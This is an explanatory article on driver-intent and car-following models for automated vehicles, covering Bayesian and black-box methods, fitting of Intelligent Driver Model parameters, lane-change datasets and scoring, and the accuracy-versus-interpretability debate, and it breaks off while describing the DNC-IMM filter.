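# Black-box models of driver intent: what they cost in interpretability and how they are checked before deployment

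## What does a driver-intent model predict, and when is it a black box?

A driver-intent model estimates what a driver means to do in the next few seconds: keep to the lane, change lane, turn or yield. Automated cars and driver-assistance systems use these estimates to respond before a manoeuvre is complete. Suppose an automated car is doing 120 km/h in the left lane of a German motorway, and a lorry ahead, doing 80 in the right lane, drifts towards the line. The lorry's driver may be about to pull out, or may have lost attention for a moment. The car gains on the lorry by about 11 metres every second, so knowing three seconds earlier gives it about 33 metres more room to respond. If the car braked at every drift, it would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow, but if it waited until the lorry had crossed the line, it might not have enough room.

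*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) found that traffic on the motorways around Cologne clusters at two speeds and that vehicles often cut in from the right. Its 16.5 hours of drone video contain 850 of these cut-ins, nearly one a minute on stretches of road about 420 metres long. Yet *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) points out that many published methods register a lane change only after the vehicle has crossed the lane boundary.

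### Intent, traits and motion

A driver model may estimate what a lorry driver means to do, how that person habitually drives, or where the lorry will be in three seconds. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), a survey of 200 driver models, describes each driver by a physical state (position, heading, speed), which sensors can measure, and an internal state (goals, habits, a mental picture of the traffic), which they can't. Intention estimation infers the driver's immediate plan in coarse terms, such as "turn left" or "change lane". Trait estimation infers skill, preference and style, along with conditions like fatigue. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how people follow the car ahead, has five such traits: minimum gap, desired time headway, maximum acceleration, preferred deceleration and maximum desired speed. Motion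 prediction forecasts the future physical states of road users, often by estimating their intent first, and it influences the automated car's own plan most directly.

Strictly speaking, driver-intent models predict manoeuvres, so "intent" slightly overstates what they predict. Researchers cannot observe intent directly, so they label it by what the driver did next. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) label a moment "left" if and only if a left lane change occurs within the next few seconds. A driver who checks the mirror, starts to move over and then changes their mind is therefore labelled as having intended to stay in the lane.

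A car behind a lorry can't see into the cab, so it can only infer the lorry driver's intent from the lorry's movements. It can watch its own driver directly, and a glance may come before any movement of the wheel. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, assembled 1,568 clips that pair the road ahead with a record of the driver's gaze, and they predict seven manoeuvres, including U-turns and stops. The system in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses a driver-facing and a forward-facing camera to identify, frame by frame, which object the driver is looking at.

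### What goes in and what comes out

Whatever the method, anyone building a driver-intent model has to choose its inputs, the list of possible intentions, how to express uncertainty among them, and how far ahead to predict.

For highway lane changes, the inputs are mostly positions and speeds. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) uses 36 numbers per frame: four for the target vehicle and four for each of up to eight neighbours. At 25 frames a second, a three-second history contains 2,700 numbers. Kılınç and colleagues mostly use 16 per frame, which are the target's forward and sideways speed and acceleration, plus the gap and relative speed to each of six neighbours.

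A model's builder chooses the set of possible intentions, and the model can't predict a manoeuvre outside that set. Lane-change models usually have three options (keep lane, move left, move right). Brown and colleagues also found models that predict a driver's route through a junction, which gap a merging car is aiming for, whether a driver will yield, and whether a manoeuvre is intentional at all. A model would need to make that last distinction in the case of the drifting lorry, but they class it as uncommon.

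Most models then assign each intention a probability. Some output only the most likely intention, which omits the uncertainty. Others assign probabilities to combinations of several drivers' intentions, which takes more computation but suits merging, where one driver's choice depends on another's.

The prediction horizon, usually one to four seconds, is defined in two ways. Byun and Kong test predictions at exactly one, two and three seconds before the vehicle crosses the line. Kılınç and colleagues predict whether a lane change will happen at any time within a set number of seconds. De Cristofaro and colleagues do the same, and note that a network trained for one instant may miss the same lane change slightly earlier or later. "Three-second" scores under the two definitions aren't comparable.

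### Four ways to infer intent

Brown and colleagues also sort intent models into families by how the models compute probabilities from observations. One model can belong to several families.

Bayesian models use explicit conditional probabilities. The filter that Kılınç and colleagues built treats intention as a hidden state and updates its estimate at every frame:

P(intent now | all observations) ∝ P(this observation | intent now) × Σ P(intent now | previous intent) × P(previous intent | earlier observations)

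The sum runs over the three possible previous intents. Read from right to left, the formula takes the last estimate, allows for the chance that the driver has changed plan since, multiplies by how likely the new sensor measurements are under each intent, and rescales so that the total is 1. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the change-of-plan step. The estimate for the lorry is 90% keep, 8% left and 2% right, and the next frame contains a sideways movement whose likelihood is 0.1 under keeping, 0.8 under a left change and 0.05 under a right change. The new estimate is 58% keep and 41% left. A second frame with the same likelihoods raises left to 85%.

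The calculation assumes that each observation depends only on the current intention, which Kılınç and colleagues concede is only approximately true. Successive frames of one drift are nearly the same piece of evidence, so counting them separately can raise the estimate too fast.

Prototype-based models compare the observed movement with a set of typical manoeuvres and pick the closest match. A prototype may be a single path, a bundle of paths or a distribution over paths. It may come from the road's geometry, from recordings or from a motion planner.

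Game-theoretic models estimate a driver's intent by considering what other drivers might intend. Some discard combinations of intentions in which two drivers' plans would conflict. Others use a table of payoffs to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver would gain by changing only their own. These models suit merges and junctions without signals, but the computation can become intractable as the number of vehicles grows.

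Brown and colleagues define black-box models as having "many non-interpretable parameters", usually set by minimising a loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from what was recorded. One example is the transformer that did best for De Cristofaro and colleagues, a neural network that weighs each moment of the input against every other. Just one of its weight matrices holds 128 × 128, or 16,384, numbers. The corresponding table in the Bayesian filter, which gives the chances of passing from one intention to another between frames, holds nine. An engineer can identify one of the nine as, for example, how often lane keeping turns into a left change and check it against recordings, but nobody can do that for a number in the transformer's matrix.

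A model that outputs probabilities can still be a black box. Two other networks in the same paper end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to 1, so their outputs look just like the filter's. Brown and colleagues don't count an end-to-end black box as Bayesian, even if it outputs probabilities.

### Where the line falls

An interpretable model is one whose parameters or decision steps a person can read and check directly. In their survey, Brown and colleagues judge that Bayesian models are generally more interpretable than black boxes, while black boxes are often more flexible and can fit a wider range of patterns. Much of the later argument about intent models starts from this trade-off. But the survey deliberately avoids quantitative comparison, so the judgement is an informed opinion based on reading a great many papers.

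The line between black-box and interpretable models is also less clear than the family names suggest. The filter has to estimate how likely an observation is under each intention. Kılınç and colleagues do this with a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the data) in one version and a sum of many small decision trees in the other. They describe the complete filter as explainable, with no black box in the background. But Brown and colleagues, discussing models of how drivers act, list Gaussian mixtures next to neural networks as examples of black boxes. On the 2020 definition, then, the filter's overall structure is readable, but the models inside it are harder to read.

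Byun and Kong deliberately combine a readable part with an opaque one. A neural network takes in 186 numbers and adjusts the probabilities inside a Bayesian estimator, which always makes the final decision. A person can see probability move from "keep" to "left" and how large the network's adjustment was, but not why the network made it. Karuppasamy and colleagues put the readable part in a layer of 17 plain statements, such as that the car is nearing an intersection, from which the model then predicts the manoeuvre. The video network beneath that layer remains opaque. Some driving systems have no separate intent estimate to check. For those that do, at least, it seems more useful to ask which parts of the model a person can check than which family it belongs to.

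### The recordings

Most of the lane-change results come from a few public datasets. The oldest still in regular use is NGSIM, which the US Department of Transportation filmed from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. The recordings from its two highway sites cover 90 minutes of traffic and 9,206 vehicles. Krajewski and colleagues found that its tracking boxes often miss the vehicles, and the data include false collisions and physically impossible accelerations. Researchers have corrected parts of the data, and *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) still reports results on both highways.

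highD, the dataset that Krajewski and colleagues released in 2018, was meant to do better. A drone hovered beside the motorway at six sites and recorded 110,000 vehicles, with position errors that RWTH Aachen's *highD Dataset* page puts at typically under ten centimetres. It contains 5,600 complete lane changes. The team flew only by day, in sunny and windless weather, over straight road. Half the vehicles are in view for less than 13.6 seconds, which is long enough to catch a manoeuvre and too short to learn much about a driver's habits. From above, no vehicle hides another, a luxury that a car's own sensors don't have.

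Its sister dataset, exiD, covers motorway entries and exits. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* that it contains 69,172 vehicles at seven interchanges, over about 16 hours. It also includes detailed maps of the merging areas, which *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023) describes as a main advantage over earlier datasets.

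### Keeping score

Suppose a model has classified 1,000 moments of driving, with these invented counts:

| What the driver did | Predicted keep | Predicted left | Predicted right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept lane | 950 | 5 | 5 | 960 |
| Changed left | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Changed right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model got right, here 972 of 1,000, or 97.2%. Precision is the share of the model's "left" predictions that were correct (12 of 17, or 71%). Recall is the share of real left changes that the model predicted (12 of 20, or 60%). Poor precision means braking for lorries that stay in their lane, while poor recall means failing to brake for one that pulls out. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)), so it stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.65 for left changes, 0.57 for right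 changes and 0.99 for lane keeping. Macro F1 is the plain average of these three scores, 0.74, and counts rare manoeuvres as much as common ones.

A program that always predicted "keep" would score 96% accuracy on this table but a macro F1 of only 33%. Real data are even more imbalanced. Shi and colleagues report up to 250 lane-keeping samples in highD for each left and each right change. At that ratio, the always-keep program would reach 99.2% accuracy, only 0.6 percentage points below their best model's 99.8%. Their model's macro F1 was 93.6%.

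Macro F1 also shows that predictions get worse further ahead. In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), it falls from 0.95 at one second to 0.89 at three seconds on highD, and from 0.94 to 0.85 on exiD, where drivers near a ramp revise their plans as gaps open and close.

Some researchers balance the classes before testing. De Cristofaro and colleagues use as many lane-keeping samples as lane changes, which makes accuracy meaningful again but overstates precision. If a model catches 95% of lane changes and raises a false alarm in 3% of lane-keeping cases, 97% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test set. With 125 lane-keeping moments to every lane change, as in the highD ratio, only about 20% are correct.

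Motion prediction needs different measures because its output is a path. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) uses exiD to forecast four seconds of movement for four vehicles at once. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and actual positions, averaged over the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the forecast. If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.5 metres at successive seconds, its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 4.5 metres. Neither measure shows the direction of an error, although an error of 3.5 metres sideways puts the lorry in the wrong lane, while the same error along the road may hardly matter at motorway speeds.

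## What do parameters mean when they are chosen by minimising a loss?

An engineer can choose a driver model's parameters by judgement, but more often a program searches for the values that minimise a loss over recorded driving. Most black-box models get their parameters this way. A program can also fit a physical formula this way, and the fitted values then have some of the same problems as a neural network's weights.

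### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, gives a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, write it as:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

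s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration. The second term reduces it as the car nears its desired speed, and the third reduces it as the gap shrinks towards s*, the driver's desired gap. Each of the five parameters is a physical quantity. The example values below are motorway defaults from *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020), and the last column follows the review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025).

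| Parameter | Meaning | Example | Driving that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed | 30 m/s | cruising on an open road |
| T | desired time headway | 1.0 s | following at a steady speed |
| s₀ | minimum gap | 2 m | creeping and standing in a queue |
| a | maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | speeding up |
| b | comfortable deceleration | 2 m/s² | slowing down |

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 metres behind a lorry, and closing at 2 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.0 + 25 × 2 / (2√6), or 37.2 metres. The acceleration is 3 × [1 − (25/30)⁴ − (37.2/40)²], about −1.0 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the driver prefers a headway of 1.5 seconds instead of 1.0, the acceleration is −3.1 m/s². An engineer could predict without running the model that a longer headway would mean harder braking, and could check the headway against a recording with a stopwatch.

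These parameters describe a driver's traits rather than intentions, but they can still help estimate intent. Brown and colleagues describe a model by Liebner and colleagues whose parameters vary with road position and manoeuvre. With a model like that, a car slowing early for a junction would fit "turn" better than "go straight".

### Training a classifier with cross-entropy

A neural network that classifies manoeuvres is not based on such a formula. A small one might take in 36 numbers describing a single moment of traffic and have 64 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The network then uses another set of weights and constants to combine the 64 values into scores for keep, left and right, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This network has 2,563 parameters,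 nearly all of them weights.

The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of samples, and p is the probability the network gave to the manoeuvre the driver made. A sample contributes nothing if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

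new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For a weight between a hidden unit and an output, the gradient on one sample is (p − y) × h, where p is the probability of that output, y is 1 for the manoeuvre that happened and 0 for the others, and h is the hidden unit's value. If the network gives 70% to "keep", 20% to "left" and 10% to "right", the driver moves left, and one hidden unit has the value 0.5, the gradient for that unit's weight to "left" is (0.2 − 1) × 0.5, or −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises by 0.04, while the unit's weights to "keep" and "right" fall by 0.035 and 0.005. These three changes alone raise the probability of "left" from 20% to 20.6%, and the loss on this sample falls from 1.61 to 1.58.

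The program repeats this for all 2,563 parameters, passing over the whole training set many times. Nobody specifies at any step what the hidden unit should represent.

### Why a weight has no meaning of its own

Swapping two hidden units, along with all the weights leading in and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. The 64 units can be ordered in 64! ways, about 10⁸⁹, so at least that many sets of weights normally give identical predictions. The size of a weight is also arbitrary, because doubling every weight leading into a unit, and its constant, while halving every weight leading out leaves the predictions unchanged. By contrast, if the values of the IDM's headway and minimum gap are exchanged, the model describes a different driver.

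These symmetries make the weights unreadable, but they don't affect how the car drives, because all of those networks compute the same function. It's more worrying that networks computing *different* functions can reach nearly the same loss. Suppose that in every recording, lorries about to change lane were both moving sideways and close to the line, and all other lorries were neither. One model uses only sideways movement, and gives a lane change a probability of 98% if the lorry is moving sideways and 2% if it isn't. Another does the same with closeness to the line. Their losses are identical on every recording. But if a gust pushes a lorry sideways in the middle of its lane, the first model gives a lane change 98% and the second gives it 2%.

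The loss favours neither model, and which one a training run ends up near can depend on the random starting weights. More recordings help only if they include cases where one clue appears without the other. The highD dataset, for instance, contains only recordings made in windless weather.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a training set contains a million samples, of which 100 come just before a near-collision. The network gives the true manoeuvre a probability of only 0.01 in those 100 and 0.95 in the rest. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so each of the 100 adds 4.6 to the total loss, about 90 times as much as an ordinary sample. But the total is divided by a million to get the mean loss, so correcting the predictions for all 100 would lower the mean by at most 0.00046. Raising the probability in the ordinary samples from 0.950 to 0.951 would make no practical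 difference to any car, but it would lower the mean by about 0.00105, more than twice as much.

The ordinary samples also dominate the gradients. Each rare sample pushes up the score of its true manoeuvre with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.05 for each ordinary sample, but the 100 rare samples add up to only 99 and the ordinary ones to about 50,000.

Training can still correct the 100. A large network may have enough weights to fit both groups, and then the loss can keep falling until it does. But the two groups may compete because the network is small, training stops early, or the rare samples look like ordinary ones that ended differently. The ordinary samples then largely determine the result. The loss contains no information about which errors are dangerous, and average test scores can hide the same errors later.

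The usual remedy for rare manoeuvres is class weighting, which multiplies each sample's loss by a number that depends on its manoeuvre. If there are 250 lane-keeping samples for every left change, as in highD, a weight of 250 on left changes gives the two classes equal total weight. The network then predicts more lane changes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Weighting also distorts the probabilities. Suppose that in some situation 2% of drivers move left and 98% stay in their lane. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs 2% for "left". With a weight of 250 on "left", the loss is lowest when the network outputs 250 × 0.02 / (250 × 0.02 + 0.98), or 84%. The network is then no longer calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match observed frequencies, and a car that treated 84% as the true probability would brake for many lorries that stay in their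 lane. An engineer can undo the distortion by dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling, but that also removes much of the gain in recall, unless the car responds to low probabilities.

Class weighting also doesn't single out the 100 dangerous samples. Some of them may be lane-keeping samples, where the network wrongly expected a lorry to pull out. Even if all 100 are left changes, the million samples would include about 4,000 left changes at highD's ratio, all with the same weight. Giving only the 100 a weight of 250 would raise their contribution to the mean loss from 0.00046 to about 0.115, more than twice that of all the ordinary samples together. But someone would first have to find them and decide how many ordinary mistakes should count as much as one near-collision.

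### Fitting physical parameters

Physical parameters don't have the symmetry problem, but data can still fail to determine them. Kesting and Treiber used three recordings, each 250 to 400 seconds long, from a radar-equipped car in afternoon traffic in Stuttgart. For each recording, they used a genetic algorithm to search for the five IDM parameter values that best reproduced the gap to the car ahead. The resulting desired speed was a plausible 58 km/h for one recording, but about 250 km/h, the highest value the search allowed, for the other two.

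This is because desired speed has little effect on the formula's output in slow traffic. In a queue moving at 10 m/s, the term (v/v₀)⁴ is 0.012 for a desired speed of 30 m/s and 0.0004 for 70 m/s, so the predicted acceleration differs by only about 1% of its maximum. The drivers in these two recordings were stuck behind another vehicle and never showed how fast they would have liked to go, so the error hardly changed for desired speeds anywhere between 60 and 250 km/h.

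A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, show that with perfect measurements the IDM's parameters are almost always identifiable, in the sense that no neighbouring set of parameters produces the same motion. One exception is a car that follows a steady leader at a steady gap. If the car holds 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and its desired speed is much higher, it could have a minimum gap of 2 metres and a headway of 1.4 seconds, or 6 metres and 1.2 seconds. Its acceleration and braking parameters don't affect the gap.

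Varied driving reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues searched for the two most different sets of IDM parameters that produce practically the same trajectory behind a leader of varying speed. One set had a minimum gap of 10.6 metres and the other 8.4 metres, with a slightly longer headway making up most of the difference. When they allowed the trajectories to differ by more, up to a mean squared difference of 1 m² in the gap, the parameter sets also differed more. Even the best fits to real driving leave an error of 1 to 2 m².

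*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) used 20 pairs of vehicles from highD to estimate a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one, under several sets of statistical assumptions. For one car driver, the average estimate of headway stayed between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds, while that of desired speed ranged from 15.6 to 29.6 m/s (56 to 107 km/h). The recordings contained stop-and-go traffic and no free driving. When Zhang and Sun started from a strong assumption about desired speed, the estimate stayed near it, and when they started from a vague one, the data were not enough to determine the value. The headway estimate therefore gives some information about this driver, but the desired speed estimate mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions.

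One common response is to fit fewer parameters. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) infers desired speed, headway and minimum gap, and leaves the rest at standard values. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) uses headway alone to represent differences between drivers. Fitting fewer parameters makes the estimates more stable. But if two drivers differ in how hard they brake, the second model can represent that only through their headways.

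### When parameters absorb the model's mistakes

The same difficulty arises when a formula leaves out some part of human driving. Hou, Kusari and Lin (2025), in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, fitted five car-following models to nearly two hours of congested motorway driving near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The fitted IDM had a desired speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a headway of 2.05 seconds. A close variant of the IDM, designed for adaptive cruise control, had a desired speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and a headway of 1.25 seconds. The two models reproduced the gaps about equally well. Both were fitted to the same recordings, so the difference in parameters must come from the formulas and the search for parameter values.

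Video from the cars showed two habits that none of the five formulas represent. Drivers often coasted with neither pedal pressed, and in slow queues they let the car creep forward on idling power. Minimising the error can compensate for a missing habit only by shifting the formula's existing parameters, which then describe something other than what their names suggest.

Another of the five, the full velocity difference model, has a parameter for how strongly a driver reacts to closing speed. Kesting and Treiber had also tested this model, and on one of their recordings the parameter had to exceed about 0.5 to avoid simulated crashes. Hou and colleagues' fit reduced it to 0.001, the lowest value they allowed, because large speed differences were rare in their queues. The two values aren't directly comparable, since the safe value depends on the other parameters. Still, the problem is much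 like the one in the near-collision calculation, except that here the neglected behaviour has its own named parameter. Reacting to closing speed matters most when a car approaches a queue fast, and such approaches contributed almost nothing to the average error.

Persistent errors cause a subtler bias. A driver who brakes harder than the IDM predicts will probably still be doing so a second later, yet most fitting methods treat each moment's error as independent, as the Bayesian filter does with successive frames. Zhang and Sun modelled the persistence and found that it fades over about five seconds. For the driver above, modelling it lowered the estimated desired speed from 29.6 to 18.9 m/s when they estimated all the drivers together, but hardly changed it when they estimated each driver separately.

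A precisely estimated parameter can still be misleading if the model is wrong. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) fits a simple growth curve to simulated cell populations that grew according to a more general one. Each fit estimated the growth rate precisely, but the estimate depended heavily on the initial number of cells.

Sometimes the loss is at fault rather than the formula. Real drivers vary from one run to the next, so some versions of the IDM add random variation. A common way to fit them is to simulate many runs and minimise their average squared error. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, prove that this pushes the variation towards zero whenever the model can change it without changing the average path. The expected loss is:

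(difference between the average paths)² + variance of the model + variance of real driving

If real gaps vary with a variance of 4 m², a model with the correct average and variance has an expected squared error of 8 m², while a model with the correct average and no variance has 4 m². In a simulation with a true noise level of 0.47, minimising this loss gave an estimate of zero. Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score, which subtracts half the average distance between pairs of simulated runs and so stops penalising realistic variation. With 12 recorded trajectories, minimising the energy score gave a typical estimate of 0.45. On real drivers, though, the models' predicted ranges were still too narrow.

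A loss is "strictly proper" if, on average, only the true probabilities minimise it. Unweighted cross-entropy, the standard loss for black-box classifiers, has this property. In this respect it is better than a loss that researchers have often used for interpretable models.

Fitted physical parameters are sometimes more reliable than this. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) fitted the IDM and a new formula to individual trajectories from three datasets, and both gave physically plausible values. Plausible values can still be wrong, but an engineer can easily spot and reject an implausible one, such as a desired speed of 250 km/h in city traffic.

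### Estimating each driver's parameters on the road

Most models keep their parameters fixed after training, so the parameters describe an average of the drivers in the recordings. Online estimation updates the parameters for each driver the car meets. A few seconds of observation might be enough to determine one or two physical quantities, but not thousands of weights.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty about a driver by a collection of guesses, called particles. Each particle held a desired speed and a level of randomness, while the other IDM parameters stayed fixed. At every time step, the filter:

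1. uses the IDM to simulate the car's next position from a particle's values;
2. weights the particle by how well that position matches the recorded one;
3. draws a new collection in which particles with high weights appear more often;
4. adds a little noise to some of the best ones, so that the collection doesn't settle too early.

They compared the result with other models on 15 scenes from NGSIM and 15 from highD, each with 20 vehicles. One of the other models was a black box, a neural network trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards a network for driving that a second network can't distinguish from recordings. The table gives the root mean square position error after five seconds and the number of simulated collisions.

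| Model | Error, NGSIM | Error, highD | Collisions, NGSIM | Collisions, highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, particle filter | 5.9 m | 8.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| IDM, default values | 27.8 m | 18.3 m | 0 | 0 |
| IDM, one fit for all drivers | 7.3 m | 35.1 m | 0 | 0 |
| GAIL network | 10.4 m | 13.6 m | 53 | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m | 113 | 0 |

The particle filter was more accurate than the black box on both datasets. It also did much better than the single fit for all drivers, which gave a desired speed of 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), very slow for a German motorway. But on highD, assuming that every car keeps its current speed gave less than a third of the filter's error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect this is because they left the headway and minimum gap at default values.

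Another reason for caution is that the paper does not describe holding back any driving data for the test, so the errors may partly measure how well the filter fits driving it has already processed. GAIL is also only one black-box method, and an old one by now. The filter needed 30 seconds of computing for five seconds of traffic, so this version was too slow to use in a moving car.

The IDM with default values had no collisions either, so their absence comes from the formula rather than the fitting. As the gap closes, the (s*/s)² term grows without limit and the simulated car brakes harder. This protects only against hitting the vehicle directly ahead. In the follow-up *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) simulated 15 merging scenes with 87 vehicles, and the ordinary IDM collided more than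 any other model they tried. They then used a version with a cooperation parameter, which runs from 0 (ignore merging cars) to 1 (slow down and let them in). Setting it to 1 for every car prevented the collisions but brought traffic almost to a standstill. Estimating the parameters with the particle filter also prevented collisions, and kept speeds close to those in the recordings.

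## How much accuracy does an interpretable intent model give up?

The survey by Brown and colleagues did not settle how much accuracy black boxes gain from their flexibility. Research on lane changes now provides some numbers, though fewer than one might hope, because many papers compare a new neural network only with older ones.

### The case for flexible models

Whether a driver changes lanes depends on how several factors combine. A slow lorry ahead matters more if the next lane is free, and a gap in that lane matters less if a fast car is about to fill it. An engineer writing rules has to anticipate these combinations, whereas a flexible model can learn them from recordings. The flexible model's advantage should grow with the prediction horizon, because three seconds before a lane change the vehicle may not have started to move sideways, so its surroundings may be the only clue.

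Kılınç and colleagues found some support for this when they compared two versions of their Bayesian filter. Adding data on six surrounding vehicles generally made the version with boosted decision trees more accurate, particularly at longer horizons. The more readable version, which uses Gaussian mixtures, was more accurate without that data. It did better with only the target's own speeds and accelerations at every horizon from one to six seconds. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting Gaussian mixtures to many inputs. Each bell-shaped component needs 14 means, variances and covariances with four inputs, and 152 with 16 inputs.

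Many of the best published scores come from neural networks. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, whose model considers all the vehicles in a scene together, reports F1 scores on highD of 95% for lane keeping, 91% for left changes and 89% for right changes when predicting three seconds ahead. *KnowLCP* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall of 97% to 98% for lane changes on both NGSIM and highD, compared with about 88% to 90% for the strongest earlier model in its comparison.

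KnowLCP is a pair of transformers, one for intent and one for the vehicle's path. Lu and colleagues supply the intent transformer with three measures of risk based on time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they carried on as they are. The first is the time to collision itself, the second is the total time a vehicle has spent below a threshold of 2.5 seconds, and the third also accounts for how far below the threshold it was. Removing these measures lowered precision and recall on highD by nearly six points. Keeping them as ordinary inputs, instead of inserting them into the transformer's attention layers, lowered the scores by three to four points. So even a very flexible model benefits from measures that any traffic engineer would recognise.

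Lu and colleagues also argue that this knowledge makes lane-change predictions more interpretable, because the intent transformer then gives more weight to surrounding vehicles. But their evidence is an average over many cases, so it can't show why the network predicted a particular lane change. Their scores also aren't comparable with those for three-second predictions, because KnowLCP predicts intent for the next time step and they assume that the intention begins two seconds before the manoeuvre.

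### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She argues that when the data are structured and well prepared, with meaningful features, complex classifiers such as neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than simple ones such as logistic regression or a short list of rules.

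Cynthia Rudin's examples come from outside driving. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model people can read. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data.

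Rudin also offers a reason why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields. A finite dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a person can read. The two lorry models in the previous section, one based on sideways movement and the other on closeness to the line, would both belong to such a set. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory and not as a proof, and she concedes that finding the readable model can be a hard computational problem. One way to search for it is to minimise:

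share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy one would give up to remove one rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule is kept only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. That would fail badly on highD, where left changes make up about 0.4% of the samples at a one-second horizon. Even a rule that caught every one of them would be dropped, and the best model would always predict lane keeping. Anyone using this method for lane changes would have to give more weight to errors on rare manoeuvres or choose a much smaller λ.

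She argues that complex models appear superior partly because papers reporting small gains often get rejected, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Lane-change research gives some grounds for this suspicion. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) reports 92% accuracy on NGSIM for an earlier model called VWC. In their comparison, Lu and colleagues report precision and recall of only 76% to 81% on NGSIM for what appears to be the same model. The measures and samples differ, so both may be correct, but the gap between them is larger than KnowLCP's lead over its best rival.

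Highway recordings seem to meet Rudin's condition, since speeds and gaps are structured and meaningful, but video doesn't because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy.

### A readable filter with a network inside

Byun and Kong built DNC-IMM on an interacting multiple model filter, an established method for tracking vehicles. It runs three Kalman filters side by side, one for each manoeuvre. A Kalman filter estimates a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by combining a prediction from equations of motion with a noisy measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. At every time step, the whole system:

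1. takes the last probabilities of keep, left and right, and uses a table of transition probabilities to allow for a change of plan;
2. predicts the vehicle's next position and speed three times, once under each manoeuvre;
3. compares each prediction with the new measurement, and gives a manoeuvre a higher likelihood the better its prediction fits;
4. multiplies the probabilities by the likelihoods and rescales them to a total of 1.

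In the standard version, each Kalman filter also starts from a blend of all three previous estimates, which is why the method is called "interacting". The probabilities update as in the filter by Kılınç and colleagues, but the likelihoods come from equations of motion instead of fitted distributions.

The main weakness is that the transition table is fixed. A lorry has the same chance of starting a left change whether the left lane is empty or full. So Byun and Kong added a neural network that compresses 186 numbers about the vehicle and its surroundings into 64, and from those computes nine corrections to the transition table and three to the likelihoods:

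corrected row of the table = softmax(log of the original row + 1.5 × corrections)

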